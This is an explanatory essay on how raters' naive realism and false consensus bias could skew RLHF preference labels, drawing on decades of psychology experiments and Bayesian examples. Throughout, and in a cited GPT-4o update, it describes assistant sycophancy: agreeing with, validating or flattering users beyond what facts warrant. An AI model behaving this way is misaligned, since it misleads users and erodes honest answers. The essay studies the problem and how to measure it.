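# Naive realism and false consensus in people who rate AI answers

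## What raters do and what the two biases are

AI companies train their assistants partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Two biases, both described by social psychologists decades before chatbots, could distort those judgements. Naive realism is the belief that one sees the world as it is, so that people who disagree must be uninformed, irrational or biased. In the false consensus effect, people who hold a view give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it. A rater who takes her own opinion for fact and assumes that most sensible people share it may mark an answer that agrees with her as the accurate and neutral one. If many raters do this, their scores could train an assistant to agree with its users.

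A rater is anyone who scores or compares AI answers, whether a paid annotator, a participant in a study or a user who clicks a thumbs-up. Suppose a rater who favours stricter gun control sees two answers to the question of whether stricter gun laws reduce deaths. One concludes that they do and the other that they don't, but both cite the same number of studies, of about the same quality. The answers also match in length and polish, which matters because raters tend to find longer answers more helpful and to prefer fluent ones even when they are wrong, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. She must say which answer is more accurate, which is more helpful and which is more neutral.

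The first answer is attitude-congruent for her, meaning that it supports what she already believes. Suppose she picks it on all three counts. She hasn't obviously made a mistake, because she may have good reasons for her view, and someone with good reasons for a belief should find an answer that contradicts it somewhat less credible. But a rater who opposes gun control can reason the same way and pick the second answer, and the two raters can't both be right about which answer is more accurate.

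"Helpful" is a looser word. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. So a rater who wants material for an argument could honestly rate the answer that suits her views as more helpful. Her neutrality score is the hardest to defend, because the two answers lean equally far in opposite directions.

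### From her choice to the assistant

Her choice enters a dataset as a preference label, a record of which of two answers a rater judged better. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the datasets that outside researchers can study typically contain the prompt, the candidate answers and the label, often a timestamp and sometimes a rater ID. These fields don't include the rater's views on guns.

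The label then feeds into reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which has three stages:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on curated examples of prompts and responses.
2. They collect comparisons like hers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. It gives any answer a single number, including answers that no person has ever read.
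3. They tune the assistant to produce answers that get high numbers from the reward model, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from the model they had after the first stage.

Nobody in this process goes back to ask whether the first answer about guns really was the more neutral one. Developers commonly assume that a stable preference lies behind the labels and that disagreement between raters is noise around it. With enough labels, noise averages out. A lean that many raters share does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accordingly treat the label as a record of a judgement made in a particular situation, rather than a measurement of quality. (The distortion they themselves propose, from stress in the people doing the rating, is still a hypothesis, but their description of the label holds without it.)

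Some labels may not record a preference. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. They list judging political neutrality among the tasks where raters may form an opinion on the spot or answer without having one.

Developers still use this kind of data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the materials for reinforcement learning. Ordinary users supply feedback too. OpenAI explains in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on ChatGPT responses when shaping its models' behaviour. These users are rating replies to their own questions, which may reveal their opinions.

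### Naive realism

The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward set out the modern account of naive realism in the mid-1990s. (Philosophers use the same name for a doctrine about sense perception. Ross and Ward extended the idea to social and political opinions.) Ross restated it with two colleagues in Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*. It comes to three tenets, put here in the first person:

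1. I see things as they are.
2. Other reasonable people who have the same information will see them as I do.
3. If they don't, the cause lies in them: they are uninformed, irrational or biased.

The first tenet has less to do with arrogance than with a step that people don't notice themselves taking. The gun-control supporter reads the answer and it sounds right, without her noticing that her support for gun control affects how it sounds. If she checks herself for bias, she will probably find none, because, as Pronin and colleagues argue, people who look inward usually find sound reasons for the judgement they have already made. She doesn't extend this leniency to other people, so she sees bias in their judgements more readily than in her own, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot.

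In *Naïve Realism and Affirmative Action*, which covers the American debate, Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) grant that naive realists sometimes recognise how their own experiences have shaped their politics, but say that they see those experiences as a source of insight and their opponents' experiences as a source of distortion. A rater could therefore say openly that she supports gun control and still sincerely score an answer that favours it as neutral.

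Sherman and colleagues describe the third tenet as working in two steps. A naive realist first assumes that people who disagree with her lack the facts and will change their minds once they have them. If they have seen the facts and still disagree, she attributes it to ideology or self-interest. The answer that challenges the rater's view cites as many studies as the other one, so she can hardly call it uninformed and is left to conclude that it is slanted. Her neutrality score then measures perceived objectivity, which is how unbiased a rater thinks a source is, whether or not it is.

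Ross and Ward were writing about how people explain other people, so applying their work to chatbots is an inference. The hostile media effect makes it more plausible. Partisans on opposite sides tend to see the same balanced news report as slanted against their own side, so people do suspect texts of bias, as well as opponents.

### The false consensus effect

*The “False Consensus Effect”* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) defines the effect as the difference between two groups' estimates of how common a choice is, where one group would make the choice and the other would not. The paper gives the example of a man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers. He knows that few people would do it, but he thinks it less odd than other people do. Popular accounts often describe the effect differently, as overestimating how many people agree with you.

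One of their own questionnaires shows why the distinction matters. They asked students whether they would rather write a term paper alone or in a group, and 80% chose to write alone. Those students guessed that about 67% of their peers would do the same, while the students who preferred group work guessed that about 46% would write alone. Both groups guessed too low, including the majority itself, but the gap of more than 20 points between their estimates is still a false consensus effect.

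Such a gap proves that at least one group's average is wrong, but not that anyone reasoned badly. A person's own opinion is a little evidence about what people think, and those who disagree have different evidence. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) therefore used a stricter test. It compared people's estimates of how many others agreed with each of many statements with the actual shares, and looked for a tendency to overestimate agreement with the statements a person endorsed, relative to those the person rejected. This stricter version is probably the one that matters for AI ratings, because a rater who tries to speak for users in general does harm by being wrong about them, whatever people who disagree with the rater would guess.

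The second tenet of naive realism, that reasonable people with the same facts will see an issue the same way, links the two biases. If a rater believes she sees the gun question as it is, and that most people are reasonable, she can infer that most people agree with her. Her opponent can reason the same way and reach the opposite conclusion. Each side then estimates its own view to be more common than the other side does, which is the false consensus effect.

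The argument has a weak spot, though. Pronin and colleagues write that a naive realist expects that other reasonable people "will, or at least should," see things similarly. Someone who believes only that they should can be sure that she sees clearly and still feel outnumbered by people who have been misled. Something like this may happen on heated political questions. When Sherman and colleagues put an affirmative action proposal to 78 Stanford students, 74% supported it, but the supporters guessed that only 46% of students would. The opponents guessed 37%, and the difference between the two groups' guesses was not statistically significant. With only 14 opponents in the sample, this is thin evidence against a false consensus effect, but it does show that members of a large majority on a contested issue believed they were a minority.

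People who are not naive realists can also show the false consensus effect, for instance because their friends agree with them. An experimenter who wants to know how either bias affects ratings has to measure both.

### Other routes to the same label

The gun-control supporter's label would look the same if neither bias had anything to do with it.

A rater might show confirmation bias, the habit of seeking out and crediting evidence that fits what one already believes. For example, she might skim the studies in the answer she likes and look for flaws in the studies in the other. This differs from naive realism, which is a belief about her own judgement rather than a way of handling evidence. The two probably often work together, since a rater who feels objective has little reason to check her judgement. But confirmation bias can occur without naive realism, as when a statistician suspects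 herself of the bias and commits it anyway.

Or she might simply like flattery. An answer that compliments her on a thoughtful question pleases her even when the topic is bread-making and she has no opinion at stake. Discussions of AI often group flattery with agreement as sycophancy, which here means an assistant's agreeing with, validating or flattering a user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described an update to GPT‑4o that flattered users and also validated their doubts and fuelled their anger.

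*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours they describe by whether a response caters to the user's position or to the user as a person. The review includes evidence that agreement and praise are separable inside language models, so researchers can increase or decrease one without changing the other. Naive realism bears most directly on agreement with a position, and it gives no particular reason to expect raters to reward compliments.

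The last possibility is deliberate partisan scoring. The rater sees that the two answers are equally good but marks her side's answer higher because she wants the assistant to favour her side. Unlike the naive realist, she knows that her scoring is biased. A bonus for accuracy or the threat of an audit might therefore change her behaviour, but would probably have little effect on a sincere rater who believes she is already being accurate.

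### The hypothesis as a chain

Put together, the hypothesis runs through six points.

1. Belief: the rater holds an opinion on the topic.
2. Felt objectivity: she experiences the opinion as a reading of the facts.
3. Assumed agreement: she expects most reasonable people to read the facts as she does.
4. Score: she rates the attitude-congruent answer as more accurate, helpful or neutral than an equally good answer on the other side.
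5. Reward: a reward model trained on many such labels gives higher numbers to answers that match the opinion a user has expressed.
6. The assistant's behaviour: after tuning against that reward model, the assistant agrees with users more than the facts warrant.

The third point may not be necessary, because a rater's feeling that she is objective could be enough to skew her accuracy scores, whatever she thinks about other people. Her assumption that others agree with her should matter more when the instructions ask her to judge on their behalf, for example by picking the answer that most users would find fair.

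For a reward model to learn to favour agreement with whoever is asking, its training data needs cases in which the prompt reveals an opinion and the winning answer matches it. Users who rate replies to their own questions can supply such cases directly. A paid annotator who judges a stranger's question will supply them mostly when she happens to share the stranger's view or thinks that agreeing with people is helpful. If the prompts give no hint of anyone's view, raters' opinions can still bias the reward model, but this isn't sycophancy because the bias is the same for every user. For example, if most raters favoured gun control, the reward model would come to favour it whoever was asking. If the raters were evenly split, their leanings would roughly cancel.

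Researchers have mostly tested these links separately. Psychologists showed in experiments that didn't involve AI that people tend to see their own views as objective and assume others share them. Computer scientists have tended to start from the preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sharma and colleagues, who analyzed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views, and Shapira and colleagues, who described mathematically how training can amplify a bias of that sort. Neither result shows whether the raters took their opinions for fact or how many people they thought agreed with them. No published study appears to have measured both biases in the same raters and traced their effect on the preference labels.

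## Why people take their own view for the objective one

Once the rater in the gun-control example looks inward and finds no bias, she keeps her verdict and can then judge other sources by it. A source that reaches the same conclusion looks competent to her, and one that doesn't looks careless or slanted.

Psychologists have tested each part of this account, mostly with American students and long before chatbots existed. Economists explain the last part differently, arguing that judging sources by whether they agree with you can be sound reasoning.

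### Looking inward

Pronin (2007) names two main causes of the bias blind spot, apart from the ordinary wish to think well of oneself. One is naive realism. The other is that people rely heavily on introspection to assess their own bias, although bias tends to work without their noticing.

Much of the evidence comes from studies that Pronin, Lin and Ross reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight biases, the hostile media effect among them, and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each one, on a scale from 1 to 9. The students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. (They were about as lenient with their own parents as with themselves.)

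Students at a selective university may think that they reason better than the average American, and they may be right. So the researchers asked 30 other students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank, with ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates, and it was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases when each was tested separately. It was not significant for the hostile media effect or the habit of crediting evidence that fits one's views, the two biases that probably matter most for rating AI answers.

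The best sign that introspection is involved is how people rate themselves on failings they can't miss. The same 30 students also rated themselves on procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. They rated themselves no better than their classmates on these and, if anything, slightly worse. Vanity alone doesn't explain this, since a vain person should also claim to procrastinate less than others. In a survey at San Francisco airport, 76 travellers claimed to be about half a point less susceptible than other travellers to biases that people rarely notice in themselves, but no less susceptible to biases that people eventually notice. However, the rarely noticed biases were mostly also the more embarrassing ones, so the survey couldn't fully separate lack of awareness from pride.

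Telling people about a bias doesn't seem to help much. Pronin and her co-authors asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, including objectivity, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70–80% of people overrate themselves in this way, and said how the most objective measures available would rate them. Of the 79, only 19 thought the measures would rate them lower. The other 60 stood by their ratings or said they had been too modest. Some of the 60 were no doubt right about themselves, but probably not all of them, since they made up about two-thirds of the whole group.

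In the last of these studies, 20 pairs of strangers took a bogus test of social intelligence. The experimenter then told one member of each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the person told they had done well thought the test more valid. After the researchers described this self-serving tendency, people in those 15 pairs said that the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.30 on a seven-point scale) more than their own (3.57).

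The difference came almost entirely from the people who had succeeded. Those who had failed saw nearly as much bias in themselves as in their partners. The comparison included only 30 people, so the evidence is only suggestive. But later researchers have found the blind spot in other groups, including children, according to *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022).

### When people know that their method is biased

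People in those studies could say that they hadn't noticed what influenced them. *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies* (Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments in which people knew when their method was biased. In one experiment, people took a test, learned that they had failed it and then judged how good the test was. The researchers had some of them use an openly biased method, concentrating on the test's weaknesses, had others use an openly objective one, and let the rest choose. In two further experiments, people rated paintings. Participants acknowledged that the biased methods were biased, but still claimed that the judgements they reached with them were objective.

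Rating paintings is more like rating AI answers than most tasks studied in this literature are. The research on rating paintings suggests that a rater could admit to skimming the answer she disliked and still regard her scores as fair. A developer would therefore learn very little by asking raters whether they were objective.

Uhlmann and Cohen (2007), in *I Think It, Therefore It's True*, tested whether feeling objective affects people's decisions. They prompted some participants to think of themselves as objective before evaluating male and female job candidates. This increased gender discrimination, especially among participants who endorsed gender stereotypes or whom the researchers had primed with stereotypical thoughts. Feeling objective seems to have made people more willing to act on what they already believed. If that carries over to AI answers, a rater who feels objective should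 rely more on her own views when judging an answer about guns than an equally convinced rater who doubts her objectivity. But hiring is a different task, and many priming experiments from that period have failed to replicate.

### The same research, rated by both sides

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) examined how people on opposite sides measure the same evidence against their own views. They picked 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so that neither side could simply prefer the better method. Students first read a card with the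 result, then a card with the method and criticisms of it. They rated how well each study had been done and how convincing it was, from −8 to 8.

Supporters rated the quality of the study that found a deterrent effect at 1.5 and the other study at −1.6. Opponents rated both studies negatively, but gave the one that contradicted them −2.1 and the other −0.3. The researchers called this biased assimilation, meaning that people accept evidence fairly readily when it fits their beliefs and discount equally good evidence when it doesn't.

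Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got almost the same ratings. The table gives each group's score for the study that found a deterrent effect minus its score for the study that didn't.

| Who rated, and what | Lord and colleagues | Guess and Coppock |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, how well done | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Supporters, how convincing | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Opponents, how well done | −1.8 | −2.8 |
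| Opponents, how convincing | −2.2 | −2.2 |

The 1979 paper also claimed that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart, a bolder claim that has held up much less well. Supporters in the original experiment reported moving 1.5 points towards the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points away from it. Guess and Coppock got the same pattern of self-reports, but they point out that the original experiment had no control group, because everyone read the same mixture of evidence. When they randomly assigned people to different mixtures, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they had read.

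Asking people how much their attitudes had changed was also a problem. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation across four studies, and polarization in the changes people reported on capital punishment. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after the reading has found polarization overall. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarization does happen but is infrequent.

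People reliably give worse ratings to evidence that contradicts their views, but they don't reliably become more extreme after reading it. The ratings are what matter for AI training, because a preference label doesn't show whether the losing answer shifted the rater's opinion slightly.

In the original experiment, students on both sides moved slightly towards each study's finding when they had read only the result. Their views diverged after they had also read the method and the criticisms, perhaps because they needed something to find fault with. In the replication, however, opponents of the death penalty resisted the unwelcome result even when they had read nothing else.

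*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. This could easily feel like diligence to the person doing it. A rater who has checked an unwelcome answer line by line can point to real flaws in it, but she won't notice the flaws she never looked for in the answer she agrees with. Because she worked carefully, she won't see bias when she examines her own judgment.

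Scientific expertise doesn't seem to stop people from taking their own view for the objective one. Koehler (1993) surveyed members of parapsychology and sceptics' groups and found that scientists rated experiments as better when the results matched their beliefs about a controversial issue.

### The same broadcast, hostile to both sides

In the hostile media effect, partisans complain that mixed news coverage is against them. Vallone, Ross and Lepper argue in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985) that biased assimilation leads to this effect, even though people who find support for their views in mixed evidence might be expected to find it in mixed coverage too. Someone who has spent years accepting the evidence for her side and finding fault with the rest will believe that nearly all the good evidence is on her side. A report that gives both sides equal weight will then seem to her to leave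 out most of the truth.

They tested this with television coverage of the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Chatila refugee camps in Beirut. Lebanese militiamen carried out the massacre after Israeli forces had moved into the area. Within six weeks of the massacre, they recruited 144 Stanford students, including members of pro-Israeli and pro-Arab student associations. The students all watched the same 36 minutes of network news, mostly in small mixed groups, and then answered questions about it.

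| What viewers reported | Pro-Israeli (68) | Neutral or mixed (49) | Pro-Arab (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall slant (1 = against Israel, 5 = fair, 9 = for Israel) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References favourable to Israel | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References unfavourable to Israel | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the coverage favoured the other. Pro-Arab viewers remembered more favourable references to Israel than unfavourable ones, while pro-Israeli viewers remembered more than three unfavourable references for each favourable one. Even after the researchers adjusted for what people said they had seen, the two sides disagreed about whether the coverage was fair. So partisans apparently perceived the coverage differently, and would have disagreed about its fairness even if they had perceived it the same way.

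The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students, but Vallone and colleagues warn against concluding that the pro-Arab students had misjudged the coverage. American opinion generally favoured Israel at the time, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned that way without realising it. The neutral students who rated their own knowledge of the conflict highly gave answers about midway between the two sides. The study had no independent measure of how fair the coverage was.

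On both sides, students who rated their own knowledge higher tended to see more bias against their side, with correlations of about 0.3 among pro-Israeli students and 0.4 among pro-Arab ones. A company that hires politically engaged experts to judge political answers might therefore get more of this effect, although self-rated knowledge isn't the same as expertise.

The hostile media effect also depends on people caring about the subject. In a pilot study for the Beirut experiment, the researchers telephoned 160 voters just before the 1980 presidential election, and two-thirds said the media had been generally fair. Among those who saw a bias, 89% thought it ran against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Carter and Reagan to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few people in these pilot studies had strong feelings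 about either man, and the election was over by the time of the second. Scores of later experiments and surveys have found the effect on other subjects, but a rater who has no stake in a question probably won't show it.

Partisans also seem to complain less about sources that openly take a side, as the Washington Post noted in an article that quotes Ross. If people treat chatbots as they treat news programmes, they could be more suspicious of a carefully balanced AI answer than of a frankly partisan one.

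### A rational reader would do some of this too

People who take their own view for the objective one may still be reasoning well. Suppose a newspaper you have never read reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion. You would probably conclude that the newspaper isn't very good, and you would probably be right. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) uses this example to show why contradiction can be evidence that a source is poor. Poor sources make more mistakes than good ones, so they are more likely to contradict a belief you have good grounds for.

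Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a survey in which nearly 30% of conservatives, but under 15% of liberals, said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reports. For National Public Radio, the figures were under 20% of conservatives and more than 35% of liberals. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that two explanations fit both these figures and the death-penalty experiment equally well: biased assimilation, which psychologists might infer, or readers who care only about the truth and update their beliefs correctly.

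Some invented numbers show how much this argument can explain. Suppose a rater is 60% sure of her own view on a yes-or-no question. She reads an answer that she thinks is equally likely to come from a reliable source, which is right 90% of the time, or an unreliable one, which is right 50% of the time.

A reliable source will agree with her if they are both right, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, or if they are both wrong, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. That makes 0.58 in all. An unreliable source will agree with her half the time, whatever she thinks. If the answer agrees with her, the probability that its source is reliable is therefore

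0.58 / (0.58 + 0.50) ≈ 0.54.

If the answer disagrees, the probability is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.50) ≈ 0.46, so she has hardly any reason to prefer one source to the other.

Now suppose that she is 95% sure. A reliable source will agree with her with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. She should put the probability that a source is reliable at about 0.63 if its answer agrees with hers and about 0.22 if it disagrees. She now trusts one source nearly three times as much as the other only because it agreed with her. Her arithmetic is correct, so whether this difference in trust is justified depends on whether she was entitled to be 95% sure.

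Suppose that people who say they are 95% sure on questions like this are right 60% of the time. Then her trust should have been 0.54 in the agreeing source and 0.46 in the disagreeing one. She trusts the agreeing source by a little under 0.1 too much and the disagreeing one by about 0.24 too little, so most of her error is in how she judges the answer that contradicts her.

Naive realism probably does its harm by making raters overconfident. A rater who takes her opinion for a plain reading of the facts, and who finds no bias when she looks for it, sees little reason to be less than 95% sure. Her scores can then be skewed even if the rest of her reasoning is flawless. We can see the problem without knowing who is right. If two camps give opposite answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, exactly half of their combined answers are right, so if both are 95% sure every time, at least one camp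 is badly overconfident.

Rational readers can also reward a source for telling them what they expect to hear. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, an excellent news firm always knows the truth and reports it, while an ordinary firm sometimes has wrong information and can misreport what it has. If readers never learn the truth, they judge a firm only by how plausible its report seems to them. An ordinary firm then does best by sometimes replacing a finding that contradicts the readers' view with one that supports it, because that makes it look more like an excellent firm. If its information is right 90% of the time, then by their formula it misreports about 5% of contradicting findings when readers are 60% sure of their view, and about 23% when they are 80% sure. Everyone in the model can end up worse off, even though the readers want only the truth.

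In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, news outlets slant their reports less when readers can check them afterwards or when a competing outlet might expose a false one. They note that local sports columnists, whose forecasts are soon tested, don't excessively favour the home team. An AI company that trains its assistant on ratings from people who can't check the answers may be similarly tempted to slant its answers, even if none of those people are naive realists.

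### What would tell the two accounts apart

Rational inference doesn't explain everything in the experiments. It gives people a reason to distrust the editors of an unwelcome news programme, but not much reason to remember a different set of references in it. It also doesn't explain why Hansen and colleagues' participants claimed to be objective after using a method they knew was biased. Finally, it is a theory about reliability, so it doesn't cover a rater's neutrality score. A rational rater could trust an answer that agrees with her and still admit that it argues for one side.

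On the other hand, Guess and Coppock's results fit the rational account fairly well. A rational reader marks down a source that contradicts her but still gives it some weight. In the example, after an answer that disagrees with them, the rater who was 95% sure should fall to about 89%, and the rater who was 60% sure should fall to about 39% and so change sides. People who criticise unwelcome evidence but still move towards it therefore aren't necessarily being inconsistent.

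To separate the two accounts, researchers would first need to ask raters, before showing them any answers, how sure they are of their own view and how reliable they expect the answers to be. A calculation like the one above then gives how much more a rational rater should trust an answer that agrees with her than one that doesn't. If the gap in her scores is larger than that, something other than inference is affecting them, such as uneven scrutiny or deliberate partisanship. If the gap is about the right size, researchers would next check whether raters who say they are 95% sure are right about 95% of the time. If so, they are justified in scoring answers they agree with higher. Otherwise, the rational account describes how they reason but doesn't make their scores trustworthy.

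Overconfidence can have other causes, so the researchers would also have to measure how objective the raters feel. They could use the 14-item *Bias blind spot* scale from Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), which subtracts how prone people say they are to each bias from how prone they think the average American is. If naive realism is responsible, raters who score high on this scale should be more overconfident about contested questions and place less trust in answers that disagree with them. On the purely rational account, the scale should not help predict the scores raters give once the researchers know how sure they are.

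Researchers could also ask raters about countable details, such as how many studies each answer cited. Guess and Coppock have written two summaries of a gun control study that would suit this purpose. Both describe a study of all 50 states, and they are identical except that states with stricter laws have lower levels of gun deaths and injuries in one and higher levels in the other. A rater who trusts one summary more may be drawing a sensible inference, but if she remembers it as having covered more states, she is mistaken, because both covered all 50.

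The hardest part is finding questions that raters feel strongly about and that researchers can settle. The question of whether stricter gun laws reduce deaths would not work, because experts still disagree about it. Researchers would need narrower questions that still divide people politically, such as whether gun murders rose or fell in a particular state in the year after it changed its gun laws.

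## Why people overestimate how many others agree

A company can ask raters to judge an answer for themselves or on behalf of other people, for example by picking the answer that most users would prefer. To judge for other people, raters have to estimate what those people think, and people base such estimates partly on their own opinions. A rater who tries to set her own views aside can therefore still rely on them, without noticing, when she guesses what others think.

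### The sandwich-board experiment

Most of the questions that Ross and colleagues asked, including the one about the term paper, were about imaginary choices. To test whether people also show the false consensus effect after making a real choice, they recruited 80 Stanford undergraduates for an experiment on "communication techniques" and asked them to walk around campus for 30 minutes wearing a sandwich board. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half the students and "Repent" for the other half. Anyone could refuse and still get course credit. Each student chose in private and then estimated how many of the others would agree to wear the board.

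| Sign | Students who agreed to wear it | Their estimate of how many would agree | Estimate by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at Joe's | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| Repent | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% |
| Both signs | 60% | 62.2% | 33.0% |

With both signs, each side thought it was in the majority. The students who agreed were nearly right overall, but only because they guessed too low for one sign and too high for the other. Those who refused guessed almost 27 points too low for both. Another 104 students read about the request and said what they would do, and their estimates were similar, at 61% and 30%.

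The researchers also asked the 80 students to judge the personalities of two supposed earlier participants, one who had agreed to wear the sign and one who had refused. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed. This makes sense if they thought hardly anyone would wear the sign, because anyone who did would then seem unusual. When the researchers adjusted for how common each student thought the two choices were, the student's own choice no longer had a significant effect on these judgements. Similarly, if a senior rater reviewing other people's labels wrongly thinks that a label is rare, she may conclude that the person who gave it is careless or partisan.

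Mullen and colleagues (1985) pooled 115 tests of the false consensus effect from 23 studies and found a moderate average effect, according to the textbook chapter *False Consensus Effect* by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári. The effect was larger when people answered only a few questions, and when they estimated other people's choices before stating their own. It was smaller when they made estimates about a broad population. AI raters usually judge many items on behalf of a broad population, so they may show a smaller effect than Stanford students thinking about other Stanford students. Klein and colleagues replicated Ross and colleagues' result in *Many Labs 2* (2018), which repeated psychology experiments across many samples and settings.

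### Friends, memory and missing details

Ross and colleagues suggested several causes, including that people spend their time with others like themselves and so hear a lopsided sample of opinion. Later research on social media fits this explanation. Zubrod and colleagues describe an experiment by Luzsa and Mayr (2021) in which news feeds with a lot of agreement and visible "likes" led people to overestimate public support for their views, although those who cared most about the topic were more sceptical. Bunker and Varnum (2021) found stronger false consensus effects among heavier users of social media, but the differences were smaller than laypeople expected.

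Another possible cause is availability, meaning how easily something comes to mind. People can remember or imagine the choice they would make more easily than the one they would reject, and they may mistake this ease for a sign that the choice is common. This could happen even when someone has never discussed the subject, as was presumably true of most students who had to decide whether to wear the sandwich board.

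Ambiguity is the explanation that matters most for AI ratings. A description of a situation leaves out details, and people can fill them in in different ways. They then use the details they imagined both to make their own choice and to predict what others would choose. A student who pictured other students laughing at her would refuse to wear the sign and expect most people to refuse. Another student, who thought mainly about letting the experimenter down, would agree to wear it and expect most people to agree.

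People might also like to think that others agree with them because it makes their choices seem normal. Krueger and Clement tested part of this idea, that people simply attribute attractive qualities to themselves and to everyone else. They had students rate how socially desirable it was to agree with each of 40 statements, and adjusting for these ratings did not change the size of the bias. A more general wish to resemble other people could still play a part.

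### Vague questions

Thomas Gilovich tested the ambiguity explanation in the four studies of *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990). In the first, questions that left more room for interpretation tended to produce larger false consensus effects. Vague questions might differ from precise ones in other ways, so in the second study he gave people either a general or a specific version of the same question. The general version produced the larger effect.

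The other two studies looked at how people had understood the options. People who chose differently tended to have interpreted the options differently, in ways that fitted their choices. When Gilovich led people to interpret the options in the same way, they tended to make the same choice. So some apparent differences in taste were differences in what people thought they were choosing between.

Students who answered an earlier questionnaire by Ross and colleagues showed a similar pattern. Some questions were about activities that people can count, such as giving blood once a year or playing tennis once a week. On these, students who said yes gave estimates only 3.4 points higher, on average, than students who said no. The average gap was 12.6 points on questions about personal problems, such as being frequently depressed or having difficulty controlling their temper. Students can easily disagree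 about what "frequently" means, and each probably applies their own meaning when estimating how others would answer.

But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. One of Krueger and Clement's 40 statements was "I have no fear of spiders", which is fairly clear. People who agreed with it thought 51% of adults would agree, while people who disagreed thought 37% would.

Gilovich's account also links false consensus to naive realism. He argues that people don't fully recognise that their choices depend on how they interpret the options as well as on the options themselves. Similarly, according to a column published by the Association for Psychological Science, the false consensus effect is a well-documented consequence of people's illusion that they are objective.

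Rating criteria tend to be vague in this way. Suppose one rater thinks a helpful answer about gun laws reaches a clear conclusion, while another thinks it prepares the user for the strongest objections. They may prefer different answers of the two, and each may expect most users to agree with her because she assumes they mean the same thing by "helpful" as she does. Similarly, one rater may take "neutral" to mean giving both sides equal space, while another may take it to mean giving each side as much space as its evidence deserves.

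Written guidelines won't necessarily solve the problem, because raters have to interpret those too. In experiments with insurance contracts, judges and laypeople disagreed about what the wording meant, and people in both groups tended to assume their own interpretation was the normal one. A developer would probably do better to replace "helpful" with a more specific criterion, such as whether the answer responds to every part of the user's question.

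### Your own opinion is evidence about other people's

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that the false consensus effect may not be a mistake. As Krueger and Clement explain his argument, a person's own choice is a sample of one from the population. If she knows little else about that population, even that one choice should change her estimate a good deal.

Suppose an urn contains 100 chips, each red or blue, and every possible mixture is equally likely. Before drawing, you should expect half the chips to be blue. If you draw one at random and it is blue, mostly blue mixtures become more likely than mostly red ones, and your best estimate of the share of blue chips rises to about 67%. Someone who drew a red chip instead should estimate about 33%.

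The same reasoning works for opinions. Let *p* be the share of people who hold a view, and suppose that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If you then ask *n* people at random and *k* of them hold the view, each value of *p* gets a weight proportional to *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>. Averaging over all the values with these weights gives an estimate of

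(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This is the same as adding one imaginary person who holds the view and one who doesn't, and calculating the percentage as usual. The imaginary pair matters a lot in a small sample and hardly at all in a large one.

By this formula, a student who knew only her own choice about the sandwich board should have estimated that 67% would agree if she agreed, and 33% if she refused. The students' average estimates were 62% and 33%. So the most famous result in this literature looks almost exactly like sound statistical reasoning by people with no other information.

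But the students also knew their fellow students, and had some idea of what those students would do for a psychologist. The more a person knows about other people, the less her own choice should affect her estimate.

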